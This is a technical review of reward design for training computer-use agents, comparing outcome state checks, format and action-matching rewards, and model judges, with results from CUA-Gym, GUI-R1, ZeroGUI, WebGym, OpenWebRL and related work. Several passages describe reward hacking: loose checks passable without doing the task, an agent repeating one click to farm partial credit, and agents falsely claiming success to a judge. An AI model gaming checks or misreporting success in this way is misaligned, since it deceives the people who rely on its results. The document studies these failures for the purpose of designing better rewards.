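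The result is 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, of which 16 are desktop applications and 94 are imitation web applications. A program can set, read and reset each web application's state, and get a list of the fields that have changed.

### Faulty rewards and the information barrier

In early versions of the system, the Discriminator had access to the Generator's scripts and tended to write programs that did not test the task. Wang and colleagues give two examples. One program sets a variable called "chart_verified" to true and then awards half the points because the variable is true. Another awards 0.3 because report.xlsx exists, even if the file is empty. Even without such obvious faults, a reward writer that has access to the solution's scripts can end up testing the steps in them instead of the result the user wanted.

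The barrier removes this shortcut, and an automatic scan rejects the most recognisable bad patterns, but neither guarantees a strict check. In one published task, the agent must copy 50 expenses from a PDF into a spreadsheet, recalculate each dollar amount from the local amount and the exchange rate, and highlight the rows where the result differs from the stated amount. The recalculation check requires at least 45 formulas with a multiplication sign in the relevant column, and the highlighting check requires exactly six yellow rows. Neither tests which columns the agent multiplied or which rows it highlighted, so an agent could get both parts wrong and still receive full credit for them.

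Another published check rewards a file's existence, though less obviously. The agent must sort six documents into folders, and the check awards points if a file with the right name is in the right folder and no longer on the desktop. An agent that deleted the original and created an empty file with the same name in that folder would pass.

Loose checks like these can meet all the conditions because the conditions test only the untouched state and one correct solution. A program can score both correctly and still misjudge the many states in between. The attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 test only those in-between states that Claude happens to reach. The two agents also work from the same description of the correct result, so the barrier does not protect against a mistake in that description. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier and the scan reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate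 it.

Wang takes the training curves as evidence that the barrier works, because the reward and the score on OSWorld-Verified rose together. If agents had mainly been exploiting faulty checks, the reward would probably have risen without a matching rise in the test score. But every run used tasks generated behind the barrier, so the curves cannot show how much the barrier contributed to this result.

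### What the trained agents gained

The researchers trained two of Alibaba's open models, using 10,858 of the tasks for reinforcement learning. Before that, the models imitated 3,578 successful rollouts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is how the original models compared with the fully trained ones:

| Model | Test suite | Original | Trained | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% | 7.6 |
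| | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% | 10.4 |
| | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% | 2.0 |

The smaller model's gain on OSWorld-Verified came from reinforcement learning. After imitation alone it scored about 53%, slightly below the original model, and reinforcement learning then added about nine points. In WebAgent-R1, by contrast, imitation provided a third to a half of the gain, probably because its older 3-billion-parameter model struggled to produce valid actions, whereas the Qwen3.5 models could already operate a computer. The larger Qwen3.5 model's 10.4-point gain combines the effects of both stages.

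The WebArena results are useful because none of its websites appeared in training. Both models improved less there, perhaps partly because of the mix of tasks. Although 94 of the 110 environments are web applications, only about one in seven tasks in the full dataset involves a web application. Most of the others involve office documents, programming, and managing files and settings.

The largest runs used a single random seed, so the results do not show how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs. Wang reported 70.2% for the larger model in a May 2026 account, while the paper reported 72.6%. In his breakdown by application, the larger model's score on tasks in the email program Thunderbird fell from 80.0% to 66.7%, a loss of only two tasks out of 15.

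The system starts 20 rollouts per task and keeps the first 16 valid ones, so a rollout that times out or produces malformed output is left out of the group instead of counting as a failure. The researchers also subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, because division can magnify small differences between similar rollouts. In the earlier Zotero group, with one correct rollout and seven side-by-side attempts, division gave the correct rollout the same advantage under either scoring rule. Without division, its advantage is +0.875 under all-or-nothing scoring and +0.35 with partial credit, so partial credit for nearly correct attempts weakens the reinforcement of the correct one.

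### More tasks or more environments

If automatic checks are good enough, adding more of them should produce better agents. Wang and colleagues tested this with three reinforcement learning runs on the smaller model, all starting from the same imitation-trained version and using about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. The run with 12,000 tasks reached the highest score on OSWorld-Verified and was still improving when it ended, while the other two levelled off closer to the starting score.

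The researchers tested the number of environments separately. Because repeated reinforcement learning runs would have been too expensive, they used supervised fine-tuning on Claude's rollouts and kept only those that the reward program scored as 1:

| Environments | Rollouts per environment | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | about 3,000 |
| 80 | 38 | about 3,000 |
| 80 | 75 | about 6,000 |

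Moving from 10 to 80 environments with the same number of rollouts gave a modest improvement on OSWorld-Verified. Doubling the rollouts in the 80 environments to 6,000 gave a substantially larger one. The experiment doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that more rollouts cannot replace a wider range of environments, because it has no run with 6,000 rollouts from only 10 environments. It also used imitation learning, where the checks only selected the demonstrations.

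### What automatic writing has and has not solved

Checks are now cheap to produce because they can be written automatically. Wang and colleagues estimate that each accepted task cost about $0.11 in language-model use and $0.32 in virtual-machine time, or about $14,000 for the whole dataset, not counting the work of building the imitation applications. Testing a task takes about 45 minutes, but the system can test many at once. By comparison, one full reinforcement learning run on the smaller model occupied 192 graphics processors for about five days. The time it takes to write checks by hand is therefore no longer a strong objection to using state checks for software that a program can reset and inspect.

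The supply of good tasks remains a problem. Wang found that writing a realistic request and a detailed starting situation was harder than writing the reward, and mattered more. His team drew on tutorials, online forums and prepared files, but still had no good way to produce many long, difficult tasks like those expert users face.

The second filter makes this harder. It removes tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never solves, because they may be impossible, but it also removes valid tasks that are too difficult for Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 72.9% on OSWorld-Verified in the researchers' comparison, almost the same as the larger trained model. An agent at this level may need harder tasks, which the filter tends to exclude.

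Writing checks automatically also depends on access to the software's state. Real websites have logins and usage limits, and nobody outside the company can reset them for each rollout. The imitation applications avoid these obstacles by leaving out features such as sign-in and real network traffic, so training omits some of the difficulty of using real sites.

### How companies use outcome checks

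The developers of NorthCUA and Qwen-UI-Agent, along with other companies that train GUI agents, describe outcome checks as central to their systems. Several members of Alibaba's Qwen team co-wrote the CUA-Gym paper.

Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* describes training in "web gyms", controlled imitations of websites. At the end of each rollout, a verifier checks whether, for example, the agent actually paid a bill or submitted the right form fields. The lab considers correct verifiers "as important as the tasks themselves", because reinforcement learning will optimise for a verifier's mistakes. It also recommends partial credit for milestones where the verifier can measure them, so that training does not suppress useful early steps when the agent makes an error later.

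The lab's advice on tasks also makes checks easier to write. The lab considers "Buy a shirt" too vague and prefers "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M". The second task requires the agent to search, filter and compare prices. It also lets the check's author test for a specific product in the order, whereas almost any shirt would satisfy the first.

NVIDIA's tutorial, published in November 2026, applies the same approach to a single business process. It uses GRPO to train the company's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL model to find customer records and file support requests, with the verifier's score as the reward. On 20 held-out tasks, successes rose from 10 to 17, and the trained agent failed none of the tasks that the original had passed. In the example with the wrong priority, the trained agent selected Urgent before saving. All 20 tasks come from the same small test application,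 so the result shows that training with an outcome check can teach an agent the rules of one process, but it doesn't measure the agent's skill with other software.

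## The case for rewarding format and matching single actions

An outcome check needs running software that a program can reset and inspect for every rollout. In 2025, several research groups trained GUI agents without any such software. They showed the model screenshots from recordings of finished tasks, asked it for the next action, and rewarded it both for using the required format and for matching the recorded action. Developers still use this method in 2026, often as a stage before training on whole rollouts.

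### How the reward works

Suppose a recording of the delivery-address task includes a click on "Edit". The model receives the request, the order page as it looked just before that click, and sometimes a list of earlier actions. It then writes eight candidate answers, a program scores them, and GRPO compares the scores. The group is eight answers to one screen instead of eight complete rollouts, and the answers are never executed.

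Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-R1*, used this formula:

R = α × R_format + β × (R_type + R_point + R_text)

Each term is 0 or 1. R_format is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are inside the right tags. R_type is 1 if the action is the right kind, such as clicking or typing, and R_point is 1 if the click lands inside the recorded element's box. R_text is 1 if the typed text has an F1 score, a measure of overlap, above 0.5 against the recorded text. The best weights that Luo and colleagues tried were α = 0.2 and β = 0.8.

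The reward in *UI-R1* (Lu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the sum of equally weighted terms for format, action type and click position. It does not score typed text, so an answer that correctly chooses to type earns the same reward whatever it types. *WorkForceAgent-R1* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to web pages that the agent reads as HTML. Its program compares the chosen element's identifier with the recorded one, so it needs no click coordinates.

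| System | Correct format | Right action type | Right details | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 for the click position, 0.8 for the text | none |
| UI-R1 | 1 | 1 | 1 for the click position | none |
| WorkForceAgent-R1 | 0.1 | 0.1 if the details are wrong | 1 if the type and all details are right | −0.9 for writing anything after the action |

In WorkForceAgent-R1, a perfect answer earns 1.1, and an answer that clicks the wrong element earns 0.2. A correct action followed by stray text earns at most 0.2, because the penalty for the stray text cancels most of the reward.

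### What recordings make possible

Training on recorded screenshots avoids the wait for a live interface to load at each step, and nothing has to be reset. It also avoids accidents, since the model can propose sending an email without anyone receiving it. Hu and colleagues list safe exploration in irreversible environments among the main difficulties of training GUI agents. Recordings can also come from real websites and commercial applications whose stored state outside programs can't read.

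Matching single actions also gives every step its own score, which largely removes the credit assignment problem. A recording of 30 steps provides 30 separate decisions to train on, whereas an all-or-nothing outcome check gives one score for all 30. An outcome check can give earlier feedback through intermediate milestones, but someone has to define them for each task.

The number of training examples can be small. GUI-R1 used 3,000, half of them single-step instructions and half steps from longer tasks. Luo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on these examples by reinforcement learning and, for comparison, by supervised fine-tuning. They averaged its accuracy on action type, click position and complete steps:

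| Test | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step instructions | 55.7% | 65.8% | 80.9% |
| Steps from longer tasks | 37.3% | 41.0% | 49.8% |

The comparison favours reinforcement learning somewhat, since it used the examples nine times while fine-tuning used them only once. The 3,000 examples also came from a pool of about 14 million. Luo and colleagues had a model answer each candidate ten times and removed those it always or never got right. UI-R1 used only 136 examples, all from phones. Training took about eight hours on eight consumer graphics cards and raised average accuracy on single phone actions from 75.8% to 88.5%.

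All these scores measure single actions. WorkForceAgent-R1 offers more useful evidence because Zhuang and colleagues tested it on complete tasks in WorkArena, a suite of 33 kinds of office task on the ServiceNow platform. Their 14-billion-parameter model completed 23.8% of the tasks before fine-tuning, 30.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 46.8% after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o completed 42.7%. The result shows that rewarding single actions can help a model complete whole tasks. It doesn't show how well the skill transfers to other software, because the training examples covered the same 33 kinds of task with different details. Zhuang and colleagues present exact matching as a substitute for checking the real result, which they considered impractical during training.

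The argument for a format reward is that software cannot carry out an action it cannot parse, so a model must get the format right to succeed. A weak model can also learn the format before it can do the task. A format reward would have given some feedback to the WebAgent-R1 model that skipped imitation and rarely earned any reward.

### Credit for near misses

Under a hit-or-miss reward, a click one pixel outside a button earns the same zero as a click on the other side of the screen. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, replaced this with a reward that falls smoothly with distance:

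R_point = exp(−½ × [(dx / σx)² + (dy / σy)²])

Here, dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the target, and σx and σy are half its width and half its height. The reward therefore tolerates larger errors on larger targets. For a button 100 pixels wide, horizontal errors earn these rewards:

| Distance from the centre | Hit-or-miss reward | Smooth reward |
|---|---|---|
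| 0 pixels | 1 | 1.00 |
| 50 pixels (the edge) | 1 | 0.61 |
| 51 pixels | 0 | 0.59 |
| 100 pixels | 0 | 0.14 |

The model in this system predicts a box around the target, and the click goes to the centre of the box. A second term, with equal weight, measures how well the predicted box overlaps the real one in position and size.

With this reward, the model located the right on-screen element in 93.3% of the examples in the ScreenSpot-v2 test, compared with 87.4% for the best hit-or-miss reward. When Tang and colleagues used the smooth reward only inside the target's box and gave zero outside it, accuracy was 88.4%, so most of the benefit came from distinguishing near misses from distant ones. Dividing by the group's standard deviation probably helps, because if all eight clicks miss, even small differences between their rewards produce sizeable advantages.

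Distance from the target is a good measure of a click's accuracy, but it doesn't reliably reflect what the click does. A click at the edge of a button has the same effect as one at its centre, but it earns 0.61 instead of 1. A click just below "Archive" in a menu may land on "Delete" and still earn more than a harmless click on empty space. Tang and colleagues tested only how well models locate elements on single screens, where the effect of a click doesn't matter.

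Smoothing other parts of the reward can backfire. Zhuang and colleagues gave partial credit for similarity between the text of the model's action and the recorded one. The average reward quickly rose to nearly 0.6, but the model had learned to repeat a common action from its prompts, a click on element "a324", whatever the task required. A click 51 pixels from the centre of a button is almost right, but an element identifier that differs by one character can refer to an unrelated part of the page.

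### When only the format varies

A format reward does not measure progress on the task. A response that clicks "Cancel" instead of "Save" can have perfect tags, and so can a 50-step rollout that never opens the right application. Developers usually give format a small weight for this reason, but GRPO can cancel the effect of that weight.

Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail, but six are well formed. With a format reward of 0.1, the mean is 0.075 and the standard deviation is 0.1 × √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.0433. Each well-formed failure gets an advantage of 0.025 / 0.0433 = +0.58, and each malformed one gets −0.075 / 0.0433 = −1.73. A weight of 0.001 would give practically the same advantages, because it shrinks the differences from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. Training on this group teaches the model to format its output better, but not how to do the task.

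The following table compares this group with one in which an attempt succeeds. A correct attempt earns 1 in addition to the format reward. The "gate" is a rule under which correct form earns nothing by itself but is required for any other reward:

| Group of eight | Rule | Correct | Well formed but wrong | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 correct, 6 well formed, 2 malformed | Format reward of 0.1 | none | +0.58 | −1.73 |
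| | Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | none | +0.025 | −0.075 |
| | Format as a gate | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 correct, 5 well formed, 2 malformed | Format reward of 0.1 | +2.63 | −0.29 | −0.58 |
| | Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | +0.90 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| | Format as a gate | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

The distortion is therefore worst on the hardest tasks. Once a single attempt succeeds, its reward dominates and the small weight works as intended.

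Yu Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, showed how damaging this cancellation can be. Wang trained text-based agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and gave them a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on this reward, the agents all ended up with success rates of 1% or less. They had learned to reach situations they could predict perfectly, where they accomplished nothing. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agent performed as well as one trained without the extra reward.

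A format reward is probably much less dangerous than the prediction reward. All of Wang's agents received a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which works much like a format reward, and those without the prediction reward never collapsed. One likely reason is that agents easily learn to format their actions correctly. Once all eight attempts are well formed, they earn the same format reward, so it no longer affects their advantages. The prediction reward kept varying between attempts, so it kept pulling training away from the task.

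The cost of a format reward is therefore mostly wasted training, and results from GUI agents are consistent with this. Luo and colleagues found that the format reward in GUI-R1 levelled off early. Giving it more weight lowered the average score on steps from longer tasks:

| Format weight (α) | Accuracy weight (β) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 49.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 47.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 46.5% |

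### Ways to limit the format reward

With format as a gate, a correctly formatted attempt gets no reward if it fails the task. OpenWebRL, a system for training web agents, puts such a gate in front of a model judge. But if every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that group, even if half of the attempts were unparseable. A gate therefore suits a model that has already learned the format through supervised fine-tuning.

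Developers can also drop the format reward once the model has learned the format. Tang and colleagues found that adding one made no difference, as accuracy was 93.2% with it and 93.3% without it. Their model only had to output four coordinates, which is an easy format to learn.

Removing the division by the standard deviation restores the small weight, but it can make the weight too small to matter. *GDPO* (2026), a study of training with several rewards, trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. With the usual division, 76.3% of the outputs had the correct format, and without it none did. The ​paper's own method, which normalises each reward separately, reached 80.7%. If a developer applies the weights after that step, a format weight of 0.1 reduces the advantages to a tenth, so the malformed attempts in the first group would get −0.17 instead of −1.73.

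Many formats require the model to write out its reasoning before acting, so a format reward enforces that too. This can reduce accuracy. Tang and colleagues' model found the right element in 88.7% of cases when it had to reason first and 93.3% when it didn't. But reasoning seems to help with longer tasks. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that completed 25.2% of AndroidWorld's phone tasks with reasoning, and only 12.2% when they removed reasoning from both training and use. The right format depends on the task, and a program that only checks for tags doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning inside them.

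### One recorded route among many

Unlike a format reward, an action-matching reward depends on the task. A program can compute it exactly, and anyone can inspect the comparison. But it measures agreement with one recorded sequence of actions, while the user cares about the result.

In the delivery-address task, the recording may open the latest order through the account menu. An agent that searches for the order instead gets no credit for that action, although an outcome check would accept the route. This problem is greater when the instruction describes a whole task and leaves the agent to choose the next step than when it is something like "click the menu icon", where only one element fits.

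Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability. An action that matches the recording is valid, provided the recording is correct, but one that doesn't match may be either wrong or another valid way to proceed. The reward for a mismatch is zero either way, so a valid action that differs from the recording is a false negative.

Recordings also contain errors, so an agent can earn a reward for copying a mistake. Yang and colleagues found wrong action types or click positions in roughly 20% of the examples in AndroidControl, a widely used set of phone recordings. Loose text matching can also reward incorrect text. GUI-Libra accepts typed text if its word-level F1 score is above 0.5. If the correct text is "12 Mill Lane", then "12 Mill Road" scores 0.67 because two of the three words match, and it passes despite naming a different street.

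Comparing each answer with several acceptable actions and keeping the best score, as *LiteGUI* (2026) proposes, can reduce false negatives. This works for alternatives that someone has listed. It still scores the agent on screens from the recording, so it cannot show whether the agent would recover from its own mistakes.

In the *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (Venus Team, Ant Group, 2026), the team rewarded format, action type, text and click position on recorded steps. As training continued, the agent's accuracy on single steps kept rising, but the share of whole tasks it finished peaked and then fell, on both phones and websites. The team concluded that rewards for single steps don't teach a model to combine those steps into a successful task, and added a stage of reinforcement learning on whole rollouts in live environments.

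### Why offline scores can mislead

Yang and colleagues derived a formula that explains when accuracy on recorded steps should predict success on whole tasks:

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

J is the probability of completing the task, and H is the maximum number of steps. M is the offline score, the probability of choosing the recorded action. η is the probability of choosing a valid action that the recording doesn't contain. C measures how much more often some screens appear in the agent's runs than in the recordings. Its lowest value is 1, when the mix of screens is the same in both.

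Suppose two agents attempt a ten-step task, with C equal to 1. Both match the recording 90% of the time, so their offline scores are identical. The first chooses another valid action 8% of the time and a wrong one 2% of the time, so its probability of success is at least 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 80%. The second is wrong whenever it departs from the recording, so its lower bound is 1 − 10 × 0.10 = 0.

The formula gives only a minimum, and the minimum is weak for long tasks. Over 50 steps, a 2% error rate reduces it to zero. The formula also assumes that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the recordings, but the agent is likely to reach one after a serious mistake. The formula is more useful for identifying what goes wrong than for predicting an agent's score.

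Yang and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to its starting model, which has learned from the recordings. They subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its possible answers have moved from the original ones. The penalty limits how far the agent drifts towards unfamiliar screens and how much its preference among valid actions shifts. Many recent training methods omit it because it is less useful when a program can fully verify each answer.

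In their experiments, the training reward rose similarly with and without the penalty. Without it, however, performance later fell both on recorded steps and on live AndroidWorld tasks. Across checkpoints of the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, the correlation between recorded-step and live-task scores was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. The checkpoints came from only two model sizes, so the exact correlations may not hold for other agents.

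The strength of the penalty matters. These are the AndroidWorld scores of the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Penalty weight | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | 21.7% |
| 0.05 | 20.0% |

The best setting scored 3.5 points higher than no penalty, a difference of about four tasks. Too strong a penalty hurt performance, presumably because it kept the model from learning.

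GUI-Libra also reduces negative advantages, since a mismatch is weaker evidence than a match. The reduction is largest when few of the eight answers match the recording, because the others may then include valid alternatives, and it shrinks as more answers match. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the AndroidWorld score from 39.1% to 42.6% and the WebArena-Lite-v2 score from 22.2% to 24.4%. Yang and colleagues note that the method is sensitive to its settings.

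The complete recipe began with supervised fine-tuning on 81,000 recorded steps, followed by reinforcement learning on 40,000 of them. Neither stage used a live environment, but the final tests did:

| Original model | AndroidWorld | WebArena-Lite-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.5% → 25.2% | 0.8% → 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.8% → 29.6% | 4.9% → 22.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27.0% → 42.6% | 11.9% → 24.4% |
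| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.4% → 42.6% | 15.3% → 26.6% |

For the smallest model, supervised fine-tuning raised the AndroidWorld score to 13.0%, and reinforcement learning added another 12.2 points. These gains are good evidence that recorded actions can teach skills that carry over to live software. They came from a version of the method that filters out doubtful recordings and limits how much the model learns from mismatches.

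### Action matching as one stage of training

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes two problems that rewards for single actions helped to fix. One was repetition, as when the agent kept tapping a profile-sharing icon until it ran out of steps. Alibaba's team built training examples in which the correct action was to break out of the loop. After this stage of training, the success rate rose by 9.5% on tasks that involve repeated operations or long scrolling pages.

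The other problem was rare actions, which an agent seldom tries and so seldom practises in its own rollouts. The team increased the share of rare actions in the training examples to about 40%, and the average reward on them rose by 6.4%. Recordings make this selection easy because developers can choose exactly which decisions the model practises.

*SOLAR-RL* (2026) tries to get some of the benefits of whole rollouts without running live software. It reconstructs possible rollouts from recorded steps and adjusts the rewards to reflect the whole sequence. The paper acknowledges that the recordings still limit what the agent can experience. For example, if no recording includes the error message that follows an invalid address, the agent cannot practise responding to it.

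## The case for letting a model judge success

A model judge scores an agent from the record of a rollout, so it can be used on almost any software the agent can see, including other companies' live websites. It doesn't require a recorded solution or software that a program can inspect and reset.

### Tasks that state checks cannot reach

Suppose the delivery-address task takes place on a real shop's website, where an outside developer can't query the order database or reset the order. The developer's program could still read the page's URL and elements, but the shop can redesign its pages without warning, and expected answers go out of date. *WebHarbor* (2026), a project that builds offline copies of real websites, reports that website changes had made 22% of the tasks obsolete in WebVoyager, a 2024 test on 15 popular sites.

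Many goals also have no single correct result. One task asks for an upcoming piano concert in the US or Canada by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition, with details of the pianist and the event. Several concerts may qualify, and the list changes as dates pass. The agent only looks things up, so even full access to the websites' records would not show whether it succeeded. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebGym* that only a small minority of task sets supply reference answers.

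The third argument is that a judge needs no script for each task. A script has to cover every end state an agent might produce. Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *ZeroGUI* that training requires a verdict only on the states the agent reaches, which is a smaller job. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because CUA-Gym can write a task and its check for about $0.43 when the software can be reset. It still holds for rollouts collected earlier, which have no live environment left to inspect, as Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *OSReward*. Judges also help to select training data. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, used one to separate successful from failed rollouts on 20,000 desktop tasks, and its verdicts agreed with human annotators 90% of the time.

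### ZeroGUI: several votes and no testimony from the agent

ZeroGUI was an early system in which models supplied both the tasks and the reward. GPT-4o proposed tasks from a screenshot of a desktop, the agent attempted them, and an open vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, judged each rollout. The judge saw every screenshot, because some successes are visible only as a change between two screens. It did not see the agent's messages, because the agent might falsely claim success. The system asked for four verdicts and gave a reward of 1 only if all four were positive.

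Yang and colleagues labelled a sample of rollouts by hand to test these choices. Precision is the share of the rollouts passed by the judge that had really succeeded, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge passed. The last column shows how well an agent trained with each reward then did on OSWorld tasks in a browser, an email program and a media player:

| What the judge saw | Verdicts | Precision | Recall | Trained agent's success |
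|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's messages | One | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | One | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots | Four, unanimous | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The agent improved as precision rose, even though recall fell. This fits the earlier calculation that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Even under the best design, nearly four in ten rewarded rollouts had failed.

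Voting helped less than one might expect because the judge mostly repeated its first verdict on a given rollout. If the four verdicts had been independent, a successful rollout with a 61.7% chance of passing each time would have passed all four only 14% of the time, but the actual figure was 51.1%. Repeated votes can remove a judge's random errors, but a misleading screenshot will usually cause the same error in all four votes.

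On the full OSWorld test, a 7-billion-parameter agent called UI-TARS improved modestly, from 17.7% to 20.2%. Training on the generated tasks alone raised its score only to 18.2%, a gain within the variation between runs. The rest came after a second stage, in which the agent practised on the test tasks with the judge's verdicts as the reward. This is possible because a judge needs no answer key, but it makes the final score weak evidence of how well the agent handles unfamiliar tasks. The agent also became overconfident. OSWorld includes 30 impossible tasks on which the right response is to report failure, and the published scores imply that the agent's success rate on these fell from about 90% to 70%.

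*VeriCUA* (2026) reports that ZeroGUI's reward, used as a baseline, raised an agent's chance of solving a task within four attempts by 1.43 points, compared with 3.21 points for a judge that also operated the software.

### Training on live websites

WebGym applied the method to the open web. Bai and colleagues combined ten existing task sets and split harder tasks into easier ones, producing 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites. For each task, GPT-4o wrote a rubric, a list of facts that must hold for the task to count as done. The rubric for the piano task lists nine facts: two about the concert's eligibility, three about the pianist and four about the event.

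After a rollout, GPT-4o picks out the screenshots that contain evidence and judges whether each fact holds. The reward is 1 if every fact holds and 0 otherwise. If a task has a reference answer, that answer overrides the judge.

Requiring every fact makes the reward strict. If the judge wrongly rejected a satisfied fact 3% of the time, and these errors were independent, a perfect answer to the piano task would pass only 0.97⁹ = 76% of the time. In a check against human labels on 80 rollouts, adding the rubric raised GPT-4o's precision but lowered its recall. Bai and colleagues found that some rubrics demanded too much, but they considered the higher precision worth the lower recall for training.

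Their agent, an 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, learned only from the rollouts that earned a 1. Its success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, each from a different website that was absent from training. GPT-4o scored 27.1% without this training. Removing half of the topic areas from the training tasks lowered the best score from 34.5% to 31.0% in an otherwise identical comparison. No developer could write state checks for 127,645 websites owned by other people, so the ability to train on that many sites is the strongest practical argument for judges. However, the test used the same kind of GPT-4o verdict as the training, so some of the gain may reflect answers that suit the judge.

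Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, who also developed GUI-Libra, used far fewer tasks and a more complete form of reinforcement learning. They filtered WebGym's tasks down to about 2,200. A 4-billion-parameter model first imitated 412 successful rollouts by a much larger model, on 70 websites, and then practised on live sites in groups of five rollouts. The reward combines fixed rules with a judge:

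- A rollout that ends because of repeated format errors earns −1.
- A rollout that is malformed, runs out of steps or gives no final answer earns 0, and the system doesn't call the judge.
- For any other rollout, GPT-4.1 reads the request, the final answer, the list of actions with their results, and three recent screenshots. It returns a verdict worth 1 or 0.

The −1 reward for format errors reduces a drawback of using format as a gate. If four rollouts fail normally and score 0, and the fifth ends in format errors, the mean reward is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The four failures get an advantage of +0.5 and the malformed rollout gets −2.0, so the agent can still learn the format from a group with no successes. If the judge times out or the browser infrastructure breaks, the system can exclude the rollout from training instead of recording a failure.

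Unlike ZeroGUI, OpenWebRL shows the judge the agent's final response. This is necessary because in many web tasks the user wants an answer, but it means the agent can again earn a reward by confidently making a false claim.

Yang and colleagues tested the agent on WebVoyager, on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 sites, and on DeepShop, which has 150 shopping tasks:

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
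|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4B model | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| The larger model it imitated | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 62.3% |

The small agent outperformed the model whose rollouts it had copied, which would be unlikely from imitation alone. GPT-4o and o4-mini judged the three tests instead of GPT-4.1, so the agent can't have improved only by learning GPT-4.1's quirks. All three judges come from OpenAI, though, and may share some mistakes.

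A typical run needed 43,200 verdicts from the judge, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents each. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained to copy GPT-4.1's verdicts produced an agent with almost the same average score, 68.3%. When a model of the same size judged without that training, the agent's reward rose while its real success rate fell.

Live websites bring problems that a better judge can't solve. In a sample of 100 failed rollouts from the trained agent, 51 failed mainly because of access or environment problems, and only 9 because of the task's wording or the judge. In *WebHarbor*'s experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a Microsoft project, notes that an agent trained on the open web never observes a successful login, a confirmed purchase or a sent message. The evidence from live sites therefore mostly concerns finding and comparing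 information, and doesn't cover the delivery-address task, which needs a login and changes a real order.

### How the Universal Verifier reaches a verdict

The quality of the judge still limits this kind of training, and *CLIFT* (2026) describes the verifier as the bottleneck for improving web agents by reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe and test the most detailed attempt to build a better one, Microsoft's Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier needs no script for each task, but its general instructions run to about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts.

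The verifier first writes a rubric from the request alone. Earlier versions wrote and scored the rubric in a single step, and the model tended to choose criteria the agent had already met. The rubric must also leave out requirements the user never stated. For a request to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its artists on Spotify, an early rubric required ticket information and links, and so penalised agents that had done what the user asked.

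Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. For example, a user may want organic blueberries but accept ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. The verifier drops the criterion that doesn't apply after checking what the shop had in stock.

It then rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the best few for each, so evidence for the last step doesn't displace evidence for an early one. The WebVoyager judge receives all the screenshots together and can overlook one decisive image among dozens. Judges that look only at the end can miss something that appeared briefly in the middle.

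The verifier scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and actions and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal an invented claim. In one rollout, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but a page it had opened gave the figure as 2.8%.

The result has two main parts. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task under the circumstances:

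process score = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply

The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Process and outcome scores differ mainly when something outside the agent's control prevents success, such as a CAPTCHA, a login wall or an out-of-stock product. If the shop's website blocked the agent just before it could save the new address, and the agent reported this, it could earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome. Rewarding only the outcome would push the agent away from the sensible steps that led to the block, but an agent rewarded only for process would have little reason to look for a way to finish.

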